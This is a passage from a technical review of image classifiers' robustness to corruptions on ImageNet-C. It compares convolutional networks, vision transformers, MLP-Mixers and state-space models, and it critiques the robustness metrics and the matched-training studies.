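The linear trend between clean and corrupted accuracy can fail when the clean data vary more in some directions than in others and the shift adds equal noise in all of them. A classifier that relies on directions with little natural variation loses more accuracy than others with the same clean accuracy. When Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93. In their theoretical model, pretraining can also disrupt the trend if the extra data contain information about the direction of the shift.

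*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can be enough to reverse this trend, so that accuracy on shifted data falls as ordinary accuracy rises. The paper also proved a lower bound on the error of linear classifiers in that setting. The ImageNet-C results above show no such reversal, and their slope is clearly positive.

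### Relative corruption error and relative accuracy drop

Many papers use simpler corrections for clean accuracy. Relative corruption error compares a model's rise in error from clean to corrupted images with AlexNet's rise. The relative accuracy drop is the share of clean accuracy that a model loses on corrupted images, so a fall from 80% to 60% is a drop of 25%.

The absolute and relative losses of accuracy both still depend on clean accuracy. On the line fitted to the 24 ImageNet-1k networks, a model with 75% clean accuracy has an expected robust accuracy of 42%, a loss of 33 points or 44% of its accuracy. A model with 85% clean accuracy has an expected robust accuracy of about 64%, a loss of 21 points or 25%. Neither model has effective robustness, since both lie on the line, but the second looks far more robust on both measures.

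Relative measures can also favour a model that is less accurate on both clean and corrupted images. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, DenseNet-121, an older convolutional network, has a lower (better) relative corruption error than ResNet-50, at 93.2% against 98.3%. But ResNet-50 is more accurate on both clean images (80.1% against 75.6%) and corrupted ones (46.4% against 43.2%). The relative accuracy drop slightly favours ResNet-50, at 42.1% against 42.9%. Effective robustness favours DenseNet-121, which is almost exactly on the line that predicts corrupted accuracy from clean accuracy, while ResNet-50 is 5.7 points below it. Relative corruption error and effective robustness fairly describe what each network loses under corruption, but they would be a bad reason to choose DenseNet-121.

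### Networks near 86% clean accuracy

The survey contains several networks with almost the same clean accuracy, so they can be compared with hardly any correction. The effective robustness figures here come from the line through the 24 ImageNet-1k networks:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | mCE | Relative corruption error | Robust accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
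| BEiTv2-B | 86.5 | 86.1% | 37.5% | 44.8% | 70.8% | +4.3 |
| Swin-L | 196.5 | 85.8% | 41.7% | 54.8% | 67.3% | +1.5 |
| VOLO-D5 | 295.5 | 86.1% | 42.9% | 57.3% | 66.1% | −0.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 | 86.3% | 47.1% | 69.6% | 63.2% | −3.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | 304.3 | 86.3% | 48.3% | 71.3% | 61.9% | −5.2 |

BEiTv2-B, Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L were all pretrained on ImageNet-21k and differ by half a point in clean accuracy, but their mCEs span almost ten points. Model size doesn't explain the gap, because the smallest network in the table has the lowest mCE. The amount of training data doesn't explain it either, because VOLO-D5, trained on ImageNet-1k alone, has a lower mCE than a ViT-L/14 pretrained on about two billion image-text pairs.

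The cause of this variation in corruption error is harder to identify, because the networks differ in design, pretraining method and training recipe all at once. BEiTv2-B and ViT-L/14 are both vision transformers but are at opposite ends of the table, which suggests that pretraining or fine-tuning plays a large role.

The size of the gap is also in doubt, because the mCE of ConvNeXt-L is 11 points lower in the benchmark by Liu, Dong and colleagues, which would put it ahead of BEiTv2-B. The smallest ConvNeXt, trained on ImageNet-1k, is within half a point of the line, so the design itself doesn't seem to raise corruption error.

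### Separating data from model size

Among released models, the networks with more parameters also tend to have more training data. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tried to separate the two by regression. They collected 36 models with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters and training sets of 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The collection includes supervised networks, self-supervised ones and image-text models. They tested each with six families of altered images:

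- random changes to hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- semi-transparent circles and similar shapes laid over the picture
- a more varied set of such geometric masks
- objects cut out and pasted onto artificial backgrounds
- ImageNet-C, with 19 corruption types instead of the usual 15
- ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sketches and other renditions of ImageNet objects

They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after they are altered. Lower is better. The term comes from work on adversarial examples, although the ImageNet-C corruptions aren't designed against a particular network. For ImageNet-C they approximated the rate by the relative accuracy drop, which understates it when a model gets some images right only after corruption. In 684 cases where they knew both numbers, the approximation was 3.1 points too low on average.

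Averaged over the six families, the attack success rate fell by 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in training images and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. These estimates come from separate fits, so each includes some of the other variable's effect. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both variables together, the effect of data shrank to 0.5 points and that of size fell only slightly, to 12.5.

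For ImageNet-C alone, the paper plots a line against training data without printing its equation. The published results for each model are enough to calculate the missing fits. An ordinary regression on them reproduces the four published coefficients to within 0.02 points. Applied to ImageNet-C, it gives:

| Change in attack success rate for a tenfold increase | Data, fitted alone | Parameters, fitted alone | Data, fitted together | Parameters, fitted together |
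|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six families (published) | −3.2 | −13.4 | −0.5 | −12.5 |
| ImageNet-C only | −0.7 | −9.3 | +2.2 | −13.5 |
| ImageNet-C only, at equal clean accuracy | n/a | n/a | −0.4 | −7.4 |

On ImageNet-C, the amount of training data has almost no relationship with the attack success rate. The estimate of +2.2 in the joint fit could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.9 to +5.2). Zimmerli and colleagues suggested that the families differ because large web collections contain many drawings and paintings, which helps with ImageNet-R, but few pictures with the noise, blur and weather effects of ImageNet-C.

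The last row adds clean accuracy to the regression, because the relative accuracy drop doesn't remove the influence of clean accuracy. Clean accuracy alone accounts for 52% of the variation in the ImageNet-C rate across the 36 models, while data and size together account for 22%. With clean accuracy held equal, the advantage of a tenfold increase in size falls to 7.4 points, with a confidence interval of 0.9 to 13.8. This is weak evidence that larger models lose less than their clean accuracy predicts. The DeiT3 series in *CNS-Bench* showed a slight trend in the opposite direction.

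There are several reasons not to read the size coefficient as the effect of adding parameters:

Dataset size and model size are correlated, which makes their effects hard to separate. Zimmerli and colleagues report a correlation of 0.59 between the raw values. The correlation between the logarithms, which the regression uses, is 0.65. Their joint fit uses principal component analysis to convert the two variables into uncorrelated combinations, then converts the result back. This gives the same answer as an ordinary regression and adds no information about combinations of dataset size and model size that no existing model has.

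**Some combinations of model size and pretraining data are missing.** None of the ten models with fewer than 100 million parameters had more than 142 million training images, and none of the models listed with more than 200 million parameters trained on ImageNet-1k alone. For these combinations, the regression relies on the assumption that the effects of data and size are additive. Earlier results cast doubt on that assumption, since larger ConvNeXts gained more when they had more pretraining data.

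**Some of the inputs are questionable.** For image-text models, the parameter counts include the network that processes the captions, so the table lists 88 million parameters for a ViT-B/16 and 150 million for a CLIP model with the same kind of image network. Most of the 2.9 billion parameters of PaliGemma, the largest model, belong to a language model. Zimmerli and colleagues also list Swin-L as trained on ImageNet-1k alone and suggest that its architecture and training may make up for the small dataset. Wang and colleagues list it as pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which is more likely because its clean accuracy of 86.6% is higher than that of any ImageNet-1k network in their survey.

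**The models classify images in different ways.** Most of the image-text models had no ImageNet training and chose the category whose written description best matched the picture. Three models used a linear probe, and others were fully fine-tuned. The worst ImageNet-C result, an attack success rate of 56.9%, came from a linear probe on a masked autoencoder with only 52.3% clean accuracy. Putting the same kind of probe on every pretrained network removes this difference.

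The regression also has no variable for the training recipe or data quality. Five CLIP models with the same ViT-L/14 design differ mainly in their training images, and their ImageNet-C rates range from 21.7% to 28.9%. The model trained on OpenAI's 400 million pairs has almost the same rate (24.8%) as one trained on 2.5 billion pairs from another collection (24.9%). The largest model in DINOv2, a self-supervised family trained on 142 million curated images, has the lowest rate of all, 9.6%.

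The four DINOv2 models give the clearest comparison of sizes because they share the same pretraining images. As the parameter count rises from 23 million to 87, 306 and 1,140 million, the ImageNet-C rate falls from 28.3% to 19.3%, 11.4% and 9.6%. Clean accuracy also rises, from 80.9% to 86.7%, so it is unclear even here how much of the gain comes from size alone.

The training recipe can matter as much as data or model size. In the results of Taori and colleagues, an EfficientNet-B7 classified 69.1% of corrupted images correctly when trained with the automatic augmentation policy RandAugment and 62.8% when trained with another, AutoAugment. Clean accuracy was 84.7% and 84.3%, respectively. Unlike regressions on released models, experiments that vary data and size by design can hold the recipe fixed.

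## Convolutional networks and transformers trained under matched conditions

In 2021, two teams trained convolutional networks and transformers on the same images for the same number of epochs and reached opposite conclusions about their robustness on ImageNet-C.

### DeiT-S against ResNet-50

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) compared two networks of similar size, ResNet-50 (about 25 million parameters) and DeiT-S (about 22 million). DeiT, the data-efficient image transformer, is a ViT with a training recipe that lets it train well on ImageNet-1k alone. Both networks trained on ImageNet-1k for 100 epochs (passes through the training set).

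Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with its usual recipe: stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, a learning rate that drops tenfold after epochs 30, 60 and 90, and no regularization except weight decay, which keeps the weights small. They trained DeiT-S with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, and a learning rate that falls along a cosine curve. They also used three augmentations for DeiT-S: RandAugment distorts images at random, MixUp blends two images, and CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another. They dropped three other parts of DeiT's recipe because these would over-regularize such a short run.

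ResNet-50 and DeiT-S had almost equal clean accuracy, at 76.9% and 76.8%. On ImageNet-C, where lower scores are better, DeiT-S scored 48.0 and ResNet-50 scored 57.9.

The paper calls this score mCE, but it is probably the plain average error rate, not divided by AlexNet's errors. An ordinary ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7%, and one with less than one percentage point more clean accuracy would be unlikely to reach 57.9%. If the scores are plain error rates, DeiT-S classifies 52% of corrupted images correctly and ResNet-50 classifies 42% correctly.

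At this stage the two networks shared only the data and the number of epochs. Bai and colleagues then worked through the differences that remained:

| Comparison | Epochs | Clean accuracy, ResNet and DeiT | ImageNet-C error, ResNet and DeiT | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, own recipe, and DeiT-S | 100 | 76.9%, 76.8% | 57.9, 48.0 | 9.9 |
| ResNet-50, DeiT's recipe, and DeiT-S | 100 | 76.3%, 76.8% | 55.6, 48.0 | 7.6 |
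| ResNet-50, best recipe found, and DeiT-S | 100 | 75.7%, 76.8% | 52.3, 48.0 | 4.3 |
| ResNet-50, taught by DeiT-S, and DeiT-S | 100 | 76.7%, 76.8% | 54.2, 48.0 | 6.2 |
| ResNet-50 and DeiT-S | 300 | 78.1%, 79.9% | 50.3, 42.8 | 7.5 |
| ResNet-101 and DeiT-S | 300 | 80.2%, 79.9% | 45.8, 42.8 | 3.0 |
| ResNet-200 and DeiT-B | 300 | 82.1%, 81.8% | 40.8, 38.0 | 2.8 |

Giving ResNet-50 all of DeiT-S's training settings closed 2.3 points of the gap between them. Changing one setting at a time closed more. The cosine schedule lowered ResNet-50's error by 1.0 point, but switching from SGD to AdamW raised it by 2.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by a point, so the study went back to SGD. Among the augmentations, RandAugment with MixUp worked best. Adding CutMix to that pair raised the error from 52.3 to 54.0, and RandAugment with CutMix barely helped (56.3, against 56.9 with no augmentation).

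Bai and colleagues concluded that the training recipe is not the key to the gap between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, but their best recipe removed 5.6 of the 9.9 points on ImageNet-C, a larger part than that conclusion suggests. With that recipe, ResNet-50 is 1.1 points less accurate than DeiT-S on clean images. On the line fitted earlier to 24 ImageNet-1k networks, that difference corresponds to about 2 points of robust accuracy, so perhaps half of the remaining 4.3 points reflects clean accuracy. However, Bai and colleagues chose the recipe by its scores on the test sets, which favours ResNet-50, and they made no such search for DeiT-S.

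Distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's output probabilities, transferred little of DeiT-S's robustness to ResNet-50. A ResNet-50 taught by DeiT-S reached an error of 54.2, only 1.4 points lower than the same network without a teacher. A DeiT-S taught by a ResNet-50 kept most of its advantage over ResNet-50, with an error of 49.3 against its teacher's 55.6.

They also built a hybrid network of about 21 million parameters by feeding the output of a ResNet-18's convolutional blocks into a small DeiT, and trained it with DeiT's recipe. Its results fell between those of ResNet-50 and DeiT-S. They highlighted gains over ResNet-50 of 1.1 points on ImageNet-A and 2.5 on Stylized-ImageNet (photographs with their textures replaced), but neither set contains ImageNet-C's corruptions.

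After 300 epochs, DeiT's normal schedule, the robustness gap between DeiT-S and ResNet-50 was 7.5 points, but DeiT-S was now also 1.8 points more accurate on clean images. Bai and colleagues considered this comparison unfair for that reason, so they compared DeiT-S with ResNet-101, which has similar clean accuracy but twice as many parameters. The gap fell to 3.0 points, and it was 2.8 points for the larger pair, DeiT-B and ResNet-200. With similar clean accuracy and a full training schedule, the transformer's advantage over a ResNet is therefore about 3 points, less than a third of the paper's initial gap.

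### Forty-nine architectures under one light recipe

In *RobustART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger experiment, which took about 20 years of GPU time. They trained 49 architectures from 15 families, including ResNets, EfficientNets, ViTs, DeiTs, Swins and MLP-Mixers. An MLP-Mixer cuts the image into patches like a ViT but mixes them with small fully connected networks instead of convolution or attention. Every network trained for 100 epochs with a cosine schedule, label smoothing (slightly softened training labels) and light augmentation (random crops, horizontal flips and colour changes). The only exception was the optimiser, which was SGD for convolutional networks and AdamW for transformers and Mixers, because transformers fail to train with SGD.

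Tang and colleagues found the opposite of what Bai and colleagues had found. At comparable sizes, convolutional networks did best on ImageNet-C, followed by transformers and then MLP-Mixers. The top five models were all convolutional: ResNeXt-101, WideResNet-101, ResNet-152, ResNet-101 and RepVGG-B3. Swin behaved more like a convolutional network than like a ViT, which Tang and colleagues attributed to its local windows and to its token grid, which shrinks in deeper layers. Larger models were usually more robust than smaller ones in the same family, but not always in lightweight families such as MobileNet.

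The clean accuracies suggest why transformers did so badly:

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | shared recipe | 76.3% | 41.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | shared recipe | 66.7% | 30.0 |
| Mixer-B/16 | shared recipe | 62.6% | 26.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | DeiT's recipe | 75.1% | 41.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | DeiT's recipe, half of each batch adversarial | 74.7% | 48.5 |

Tang and colleagues define the score as 100% minus mCE, but their numbers, like those of Bai and colleagues, fit plain accuracy on corrupted images better. Under the stated definition, the score of 41.4 would mean an mCE of 58.6%, which is low for an ordinary ResNet-50.

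Under the shared recipe, ViT-B/16 is almost 10 points less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images. When Tang and colleagues trained it with DeiT's recipe, its robustness score rose by 11.5 points and matched ResNet-50's, although its clean accuracy was still 1.2 points lower. Dropout alone, which switches off random units during training, raised the ViT's score from 29.9 to 40.5. Their ranking of transformers below convolutional networks therefore holds for networks trained with light augmentation, which is not normally used for a ViT on ImageNet-1k.

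The two experiments still give different results when the transformer is trained with DeiT's recipe. The ResNet-50s classify about 42% and 41% of corrupted images correctly, but DeiT-S gets 52% in Bai and colleagues' experiment and ViT-B/16 gets 41.5% in Tang and colleagues'. The transformers' clean accuracies differ by less than two points, too little to explain the gap. ViT-B/16 has four times as many parameters as DeiT-S and should overfit more easily on ImageNet-1k, which might explain it, but neither team tested this.

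### MLP-Mixers among released models

Morrison, Gilby and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Corruption Robustness*, also looked at all three kinds of design, but used 20 released networks instead of training their own. They averaged error over severities 2 and 5 only and didn't divide by AlexNet's error, so their scores aren't comparable with a standard mCE:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Average error |
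|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 76.0% | 65.5% |
| MLP-Mixer-B | 60 | 72.5% | 65.5% |
| MLP-Mixer-L | 208 | 68.3% | 69.7% |
| ViT-B | 86 | 75.7% | 58.6% |
| DeiT-Ti | 5 | 71.9% | 60.1% |
| DeiT-S | 22 | 79.7% | 47.8% |
| Swin-T | 28 | 80.9% | 50.7% |

DeiT-Ti makes fewer errors on corrupted images than ResNet-50, despite having a fifth of the parameters and 4 percentage points lower clean accuracy. Morrison and colleagues concluded that vision transformers are inherently more robust than ResNet-50 and MLP-Mixers, but "inherently" is too strong because the transformers were trained with newer recipes and some with more data. Their best model, Swin-L, reached 85.9% clean accuracy and was almost certainly pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The Mixer results are easier to accept, since Mixers also came last when Tang and colleagues trained every network the same way.

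### The objection to a shared recipe

In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania argued against training convolutional networks and transformers with the same recipe, because doing so harms one or the other. They pointed to DeiT, which does much worse after Bai and colleagues cut its training to 100 epochs and removed some of its regularization. They also argued that comparing two networks that are both below their best tells little to someone who wants the most robust network.

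This objection applies more strongly to the 100-epoch comparisons and *RobustART* than to the rest of the work by Bai and colleagues, who also ran DeiT's 300-epoch schedule and still found a gap of about 3 points at equal clean accuracy. But those runs trained the ResNets with the transformer's recipe, which may have put the ResNets at a disadvantage instead.

Pinto and colleagues also objected to matching networks by parameter count. ViT-L/32 and ViT-L/16 both have about 305 million parameters, but ViT-L/16 uses four times as much computation because it divides each image into more, smaller patches. ViT-L/32 is less accurate than ViT-B/16, which has under a third of the parameters.

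In their own comparison, they left each family's recipe alone and used networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k. ConvNeXt came out level with the best transformers or slightly ahead:

| Network | Clean | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.5% | 75.4% | 62.5% | 52.6% | 48.6% |
| Swin-B | 84.7% | 74.7% | 59.6% | 49.7% | 45.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 86.3% | 76.8% | 64.6% | 58.2% | 50.1% |
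| Swin-L | 85.8% | 76.7% | 64.2% | 59.5% | 48.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | 84.4% | 74.3% | 61.5% | 47.1% | 46.0% |

ConvNeXt has no self-attention, so a network can evidently do this well without it. Pinto and colleagues also tested whether attention helps a network learn better features. They joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, so that both halves predicted the label, and fine-tuned each network on these pairs. Then they randomized one half at a time. Every network kept at least 95% accuracy when the photographs were randomized but fell to about 50%, which is chance, when the digits were. Both convolutional networks and transformers had learned the easier digits and ignored the photographs. Pinto and colleagues concluded that self-attention deserves less credit than it usually gets. They suspected that design choices borrowed from transformers, such as smoother activation functions and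 a different normalization, account for much of the benefit, but said that this needs further analysis.

These results do not settle the question for corruptions. The four shifted sets contain no artificial noise, blur or compression, and Taori and colleagues found only a weak link between effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and on corrupted images.

### ConvNeXt and Swin on ImageNet-C

The figures that Liu and colleagues published with ConvNeXt fill part of this gap. ConvNeXt and Swin have nearly the same size and computation, and both trained on ImageNet-1k with similar recipes. The comparison also includes RVT, a transformer designed for robustness:

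| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 28.6 | 82.1% | 53.2% |
| Swin-T | 28.3 | 81.2% | 62.0% |
| RVT-S | 23.3 | 81.9% | 49.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88.6 | 83.8% | 46.8% |
| Swin-B | 87.8 | 83.4% | 54.4% |
| RVT-B | 91.8 | 82.6% | 46.8% |

ConvNeXt beats Swin by 8.8 points at the small size and 7.6 at the larger one, far more than its small lead in clean accuracy would suggest. This does not establish convolution as the more robust design, because the transformer RVT-S beats ConvNeXt-T, and RVT-B ties with ConvNeXt-B despite being 1.2 points less accurate on clean images. On ImageNet-C̄, RVT leads at both sizes.

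Swin may also be less robust to corruption than some other transformers, so a convolutional network that outperforms it does not necessarily outperform transformers in general. In the released models that Morrison and colleagues tested, DeiT-S made fewer errors on corrupted images than Swin-T, although Swin-T was 1.2 points more accurate on clean ones.

Measurements of ConvNeXt's lead differ between papers. Liu, Dong and colleagues got the same mCEs for ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B. But Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, reported an mCE of 53.6% for a ConvNeXt-B with 84.0% clean accuracy, which would put it less than a point ahead of Swin-B. They didn't include Swin-B in the same comparison, so their figure casts doubt on the size of the lead but doesn't provide a new estimate of it.

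Their main subject is a method for refining robust pathways inside a network, but their baselines show what the recipe alone can do:

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | standard | 75.7% | 76.7% |
| ResNet-50 | with AugMix | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| ResNet-50 | with MixUp | 76.7% | 71.7% |
| ResNet-50 | modern recipe | 80.7% | 66.5% |
| MobileNetV2 | standard | 71.4% | 86.2% |
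| MobileNetV2 | modern recipe | 72.1% | 86.1% |

MixUp on its own lowers ResNet-50's mCE by 5 points and hardly changes its clean accuracy. The modern recipe lowers ResNet-50's mCE by 10 points, which is more than the gap between ConvNeXt and Swin at either size. For MobileNetV2, a small network built for phones, the modern recipe barely changes performance on ImageNet-C.

### State-space models

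A newer family of networks, the state-space models, uses neither plain convolution nor full attention to combine information across the image. They read the patches in sequence and keep a running summary. At each step $t$, the network updates its state $h_t$ from the previous state and the new patch $x_t$, and computes an output $y_t$:

$$h_t = \bar{A}h_{t-1} + \bar{B}x_t, \qquad y_t = Ch_t$$

In Mamba, the best-known version, these matrices change with the input. Computation grows in proportion to the number of patches, whereas in full self-attention it grows with the square of that number. VMamba scans each image in four directions, and MambaVision combines Mamba layers with attention.

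Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*, tested released networks at three sizes on ImageNet-C, with 19 corruption types. They divided errors by ResNet-50's rather than AlexNet's, so these values are only comparable with each other. Clean accuracy stands in brackets:

| Size | ConvNeXt | Swin | ViT | VMamba | MambaVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
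| Tiny | 67.6 (81.9%) | 77.9 (80.9%) | see below | 65.1 (82.3%) | 66.6 (82.1%) |
| Small | 59.5 (82.8%) | 63.0 (82.9%) | 79.3 (81.4%) | 53.1 (83.5%) | 50.5 (83.2%) |
| Base | 56.9 (83.8%) | 65.0 (83.1%) | 42.3 (84.4%) | 53.8 (83.8%) | 49.6 (84.0%) |

The published column headings for corruption error and out-of-distribution accuracy appear to be swapped, since one of the listed accuracies is 153.7. That value, for the tiny ViT, is hard to believe even as a corruption error, because it would mean the network misclassifies about nine in ten corrupted images, more than AlexNet does.

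The base row is the most useful because ConvNeXt, VMamba and MambaVision have almost the same clean accuracy there. VMamba's error is 3 points lower than ConvNeXt's, and MambaVision's is 7 points lower. The base ViT has the lowest error, which Malik and colleagues attributed to its ImageNet-21k pretraining. The networks match in size, but each was trained with its makers' own recipe.

In *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (2024), VMamba led by 5.9 points on ImageNet-C at the tiny size and beat Swin-S by 5.6 points, but at the base size it was only about a point better than the best transformer, or worse.

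*RNN as Linear Transformer* (2025) matches training conditions more closely. It compares a ViT, a Mamba network and a ViT with linear attention, which takes less compute. All three have the same number of parameters, and the training settings follow the ViT's with only minor changes, such as a looser limit on gradient size. Under distribution shift, the ViT did best, Mamba came second and the linear version did clearly worse. But the shifted sets were ImageNetV2, -Sketch, -A and -R, the same four that Pinto and colleagues used, so the comparison with the most closely matched training did not test corruption robustness.

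### What "matched" can mean

Any training recipe shared by convolutional networks and transformers favours one family. SGD suits ResNets but fails for transformers. Bai and colleagues attributed this to gradients in attention layers that differ greatly in size, and AdamW evens out the updates. But AdamW lowers a ResNet-50's accuracy on both clean and corrupted images. Tang and colleagues therefore let the optimizer differ and matched everything else. That included augmentation, which also favours one family or the other, and the level they used left ViT-B/16 with 66.7% clean accuracy.

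Augmentation also complicates the comparison because some of it resembles the test. RandAugment's distortions include changes in brightness and contrast, which are both ImageNet-C corruption types, and even the light recipe in *RobustART* changes colours at random. These recipes resemble, in a milder form, the training on test corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich advised against. Giving both families the same augmentation removes the most obvious unfairness, but they don't benefit equally. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, AugMix raised ResNet-50's ImageNet-C score by 2.9 points and Mixer-B/16's by 13.7.

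A single number therefore can't express how much a design contributes to corruption robustness. The same DeiT-S model leads ResNet-50 by 4.3 to 9.9 points, depending on ResNet-50's training recipe. Under the light recipe of Tang and colleagues, ViT-B/16 trails ResNet-50 by 11 points.

A fairer test would give each family its own recipe, found by a search of the same size and tuned on corruptions outside the test set, such as the four that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for this purpose. It would then compare networks with equal clean accuracy. Bai and colleagues came closest, but they searched only on the ResNet side and chose the winner by its test scores. ConvNeXt was not yet available to them, and comparing it with a well-tuned ViT in this way would be more informative about attention than another comparison with ResNet-50.

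## Experiments that change one design element at a time

To identify which parts of a network make it more robust, researchers have changed ResNets and vision transformers one element at a time and retrained them after each change. Matched training runs of different networks can only show which network is more robust.

### Transformer features in a ResNet

In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022), Wang, Bai and colleagues built convolutional networks with three features of vision transformers but no attention. They cut the input into patches, enlarged the filters, and removed most of the activation functions (the nonlinear steps between layers) and normalization layers (which rescale a layer's values). They trained all the networks on ImageNet-1k with DeiT's 300-epoch recipe, and each network used about as much computation as DeiT-S. Bai had also led the 2021 study that attributed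 DeiT-S's lead over ResNet-50 to architecture.

They tried the changes in four versions of the ResNet block, all of which filter each channel separately. The table gives results for the version with the same layer order as ConvNeXt, which starts out with 3×3 filters. As in the 2021 study, the corruption scores appear to be plain error rates: DeiT-S scores 42.8% here, against a standard mCE of 54.6% in other papers. The last column gives effective robustness in points, calculated from the line fitted earlier to 24 ImageNet-1k networks:

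| Network | Clean accuracy | Average corruption error | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.4% | 51.2% | +0.3 |
| Modified ResNet, the starting point | 79.7% | 47.9% | +0.8 |
| with 16-pixel patches | 77.9% | 43.9% | +8.6 |
| with one activation and one normalization per block | 80.5% | 45.0% | +2.0 |
| with 11×11 filters, one activation, one normalization | 81.4% | 42.9% | +2.1 |
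| with patches and 11×11 filters | 78.0% | 43.7% | +8.6 |
| with patches, one activation, one normalization | 79.1% | 41.5% | +8.5 |
| with all three changes | 79.2% | 40.9% | +8.9 |
| DeiT-S | 79.8% | 42.8% | +5.7 |

Nearly all of the effective robustness comes from the patches, which lower corruption error by 4 points even though they also lower clean accuracy. Wider filters and fewer layers mostly improve clean accuracy, and that improvement predicts most of the fall in corruption error. An effective robustness of +2 is within the usual scatter around the line that predicts corruption robustness from clean accuracy, but +8 is not.

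Wang, Bai and colleagues replaced the ResNet's first convolutional layer and its pooling layer with a patch layer like ViT's. They then removed some of the later downsampling steps and added blocks to keep the computation constant. Patches 16 pixels wide lowered corruption error by 4.0 to 5.8 points across the four versions of the block, but also lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 to 2.1 points. Patches 8 pixels wide lowered corruption error by 1.6 to 2.8 points and barely changed clean accuracy. With 4-pixel patches, corruption error rose by about a point in three of the four versions.

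The gain seems to come from covering a large area with a single filter. The coarse grid alone doesn't explain it, because a stack of four small convolutions that shrinks the image just as much gave at most 1.7 points of improvement, and none in two of the versions.

Widening the later filters from 3 to 13 positions improved both clean accuracy and robustness, with smaller gains at the largest sizes. When the network already used 16-pixel patches, however, 11×11 filters lowered corruption error by 1.8 points in one version and by only 0.1 or 0.2 in two others.

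Removing activation functions is riskier, because the position of the remaining one matters. In the version shown in the table, keeping only the activation after the channel-expanding layer gave 80.1% clean accuracy and 47.3% corruption error, compared with 67.8% and 65.0% for keeping only the one before it. Also removing two of the three normalization layers changed corruption error by between −2.3 and +0.6 points, depending on the version. Some of these figures are doubtful, because two rows of the published normalization results are identical for two different blocks.

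With all three changes, the four versions of the convolutional network had corruption errors of 40.9% to 42.3%, against 42.8% for DeiT-S. Averaged over three training runs each, their corruption error was 0.9 to 1.6 points lower than DeiT-S's, and their clean accuracy was 0.1 to 0.6 points lower. At DeiT-B's size, the best version had a corruption error of 35.1% and clean accuracy of 81.9%, against 37.9% and 81.8% for DeiT-B. That comparison is less controlled, since the larger convolutional networks used ConvNeXt's training recipe. On ImageNet-C, a network without attention can evidently match a transformer of its size. The advantage didn't extend to the natural photographs of ImageNet-A, where DeiT-S classified 19.9% correctly and the convolutional networks 11.8% to 14.0%.

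### Detail against averaging over noise

A wide filter can average noise away. Suppose a filter takes the plain average of $k \times k$ pixels, so each pixel has weight $1/k^2$, and suppose the noise at each pixel is independent with variance $\sigma^2$. The noise in the output then has variance

$$k^2 \cdot \left(\frac{1}{k^2}\right)^2 \sigma^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{k^2}$$

The same average also erases real detail smaller than $k$ pixels, such as a bird's markings. The hundreds of learned filters in a patch layer needn't average at all, so how much noise they remove depends on training. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (Kim, Kawano et al., 2025) proves that noise energy falls at least as fast as $C/k^2$, for some constant $C$, if the filters suppress fine detail in proportion to their width. Doubling the patch width from 16 to 32 pixels then cuts the noise energy to a quarter. The proof doesn't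 apply to blur or fog, which don't vary independently from pixel to pixel.

Kim and colleagues also tested 1,174 released models on ImageNet photographs with added Gaussian noise, and ranked them by accuracy before and after. They counted a model as robust if it climbed in the ranking. These three ViT-B models differ only in patch width:

| Patch width (pixels) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with noise | Change in rank |
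|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.8% | 73.5% | 145th to 118th |
| 16 | 84.5% | 71.2% | 257th to 192nd |
| 32 | 80.7% | 65.3% | 719th to 392nd |

The paper recommends the model with 32-pixel patches, but the model with 8-pixel patches is the better choice for anyone with enough compute. Its accuracy on noisy images is 8 points higher, and noise lowers its accuracy by less. The paper chose the 32-pixel model because it rose the most places between the ranking on clean images and the ranking on noisy ones. That model handles noise better than most models with similar clean accuracy, but the 8-pixel model ranked too high on clean images to rise far.

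This seems to contradict the ResNet experiments, in which larger patches raised accuracy on corrupted images. Computation probably explains the difference, since Wang, Bai and colleagues held it constant, whereas a ViT needs more of it as its patches get smaller.

Small patches help most when the task depends on fine detail. *Effect of Patch Size on Fine-Tuning Vision Transformers* (2026) covers fine-tuning on medical images. On one dataset, accuracy averaged over classes rose from 50% with 224-pixel patches to 78% with 4-pixel patches, then fell with 2-pixel and 1-pixel patches. These results are all for clean images.

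Kim and colleagues also ran controlled experiments, training ResNet-50s on five small datasets of pets, birds, cars, aircraft and assorted objects. Accuracy on noisy images rose when the first layer's filters were wider and when the input images were smaller. Like wider filters, smaller inputs average over noise, provided that resizing blends neighbouring pixels. Research on downsampling filters examines this blending.

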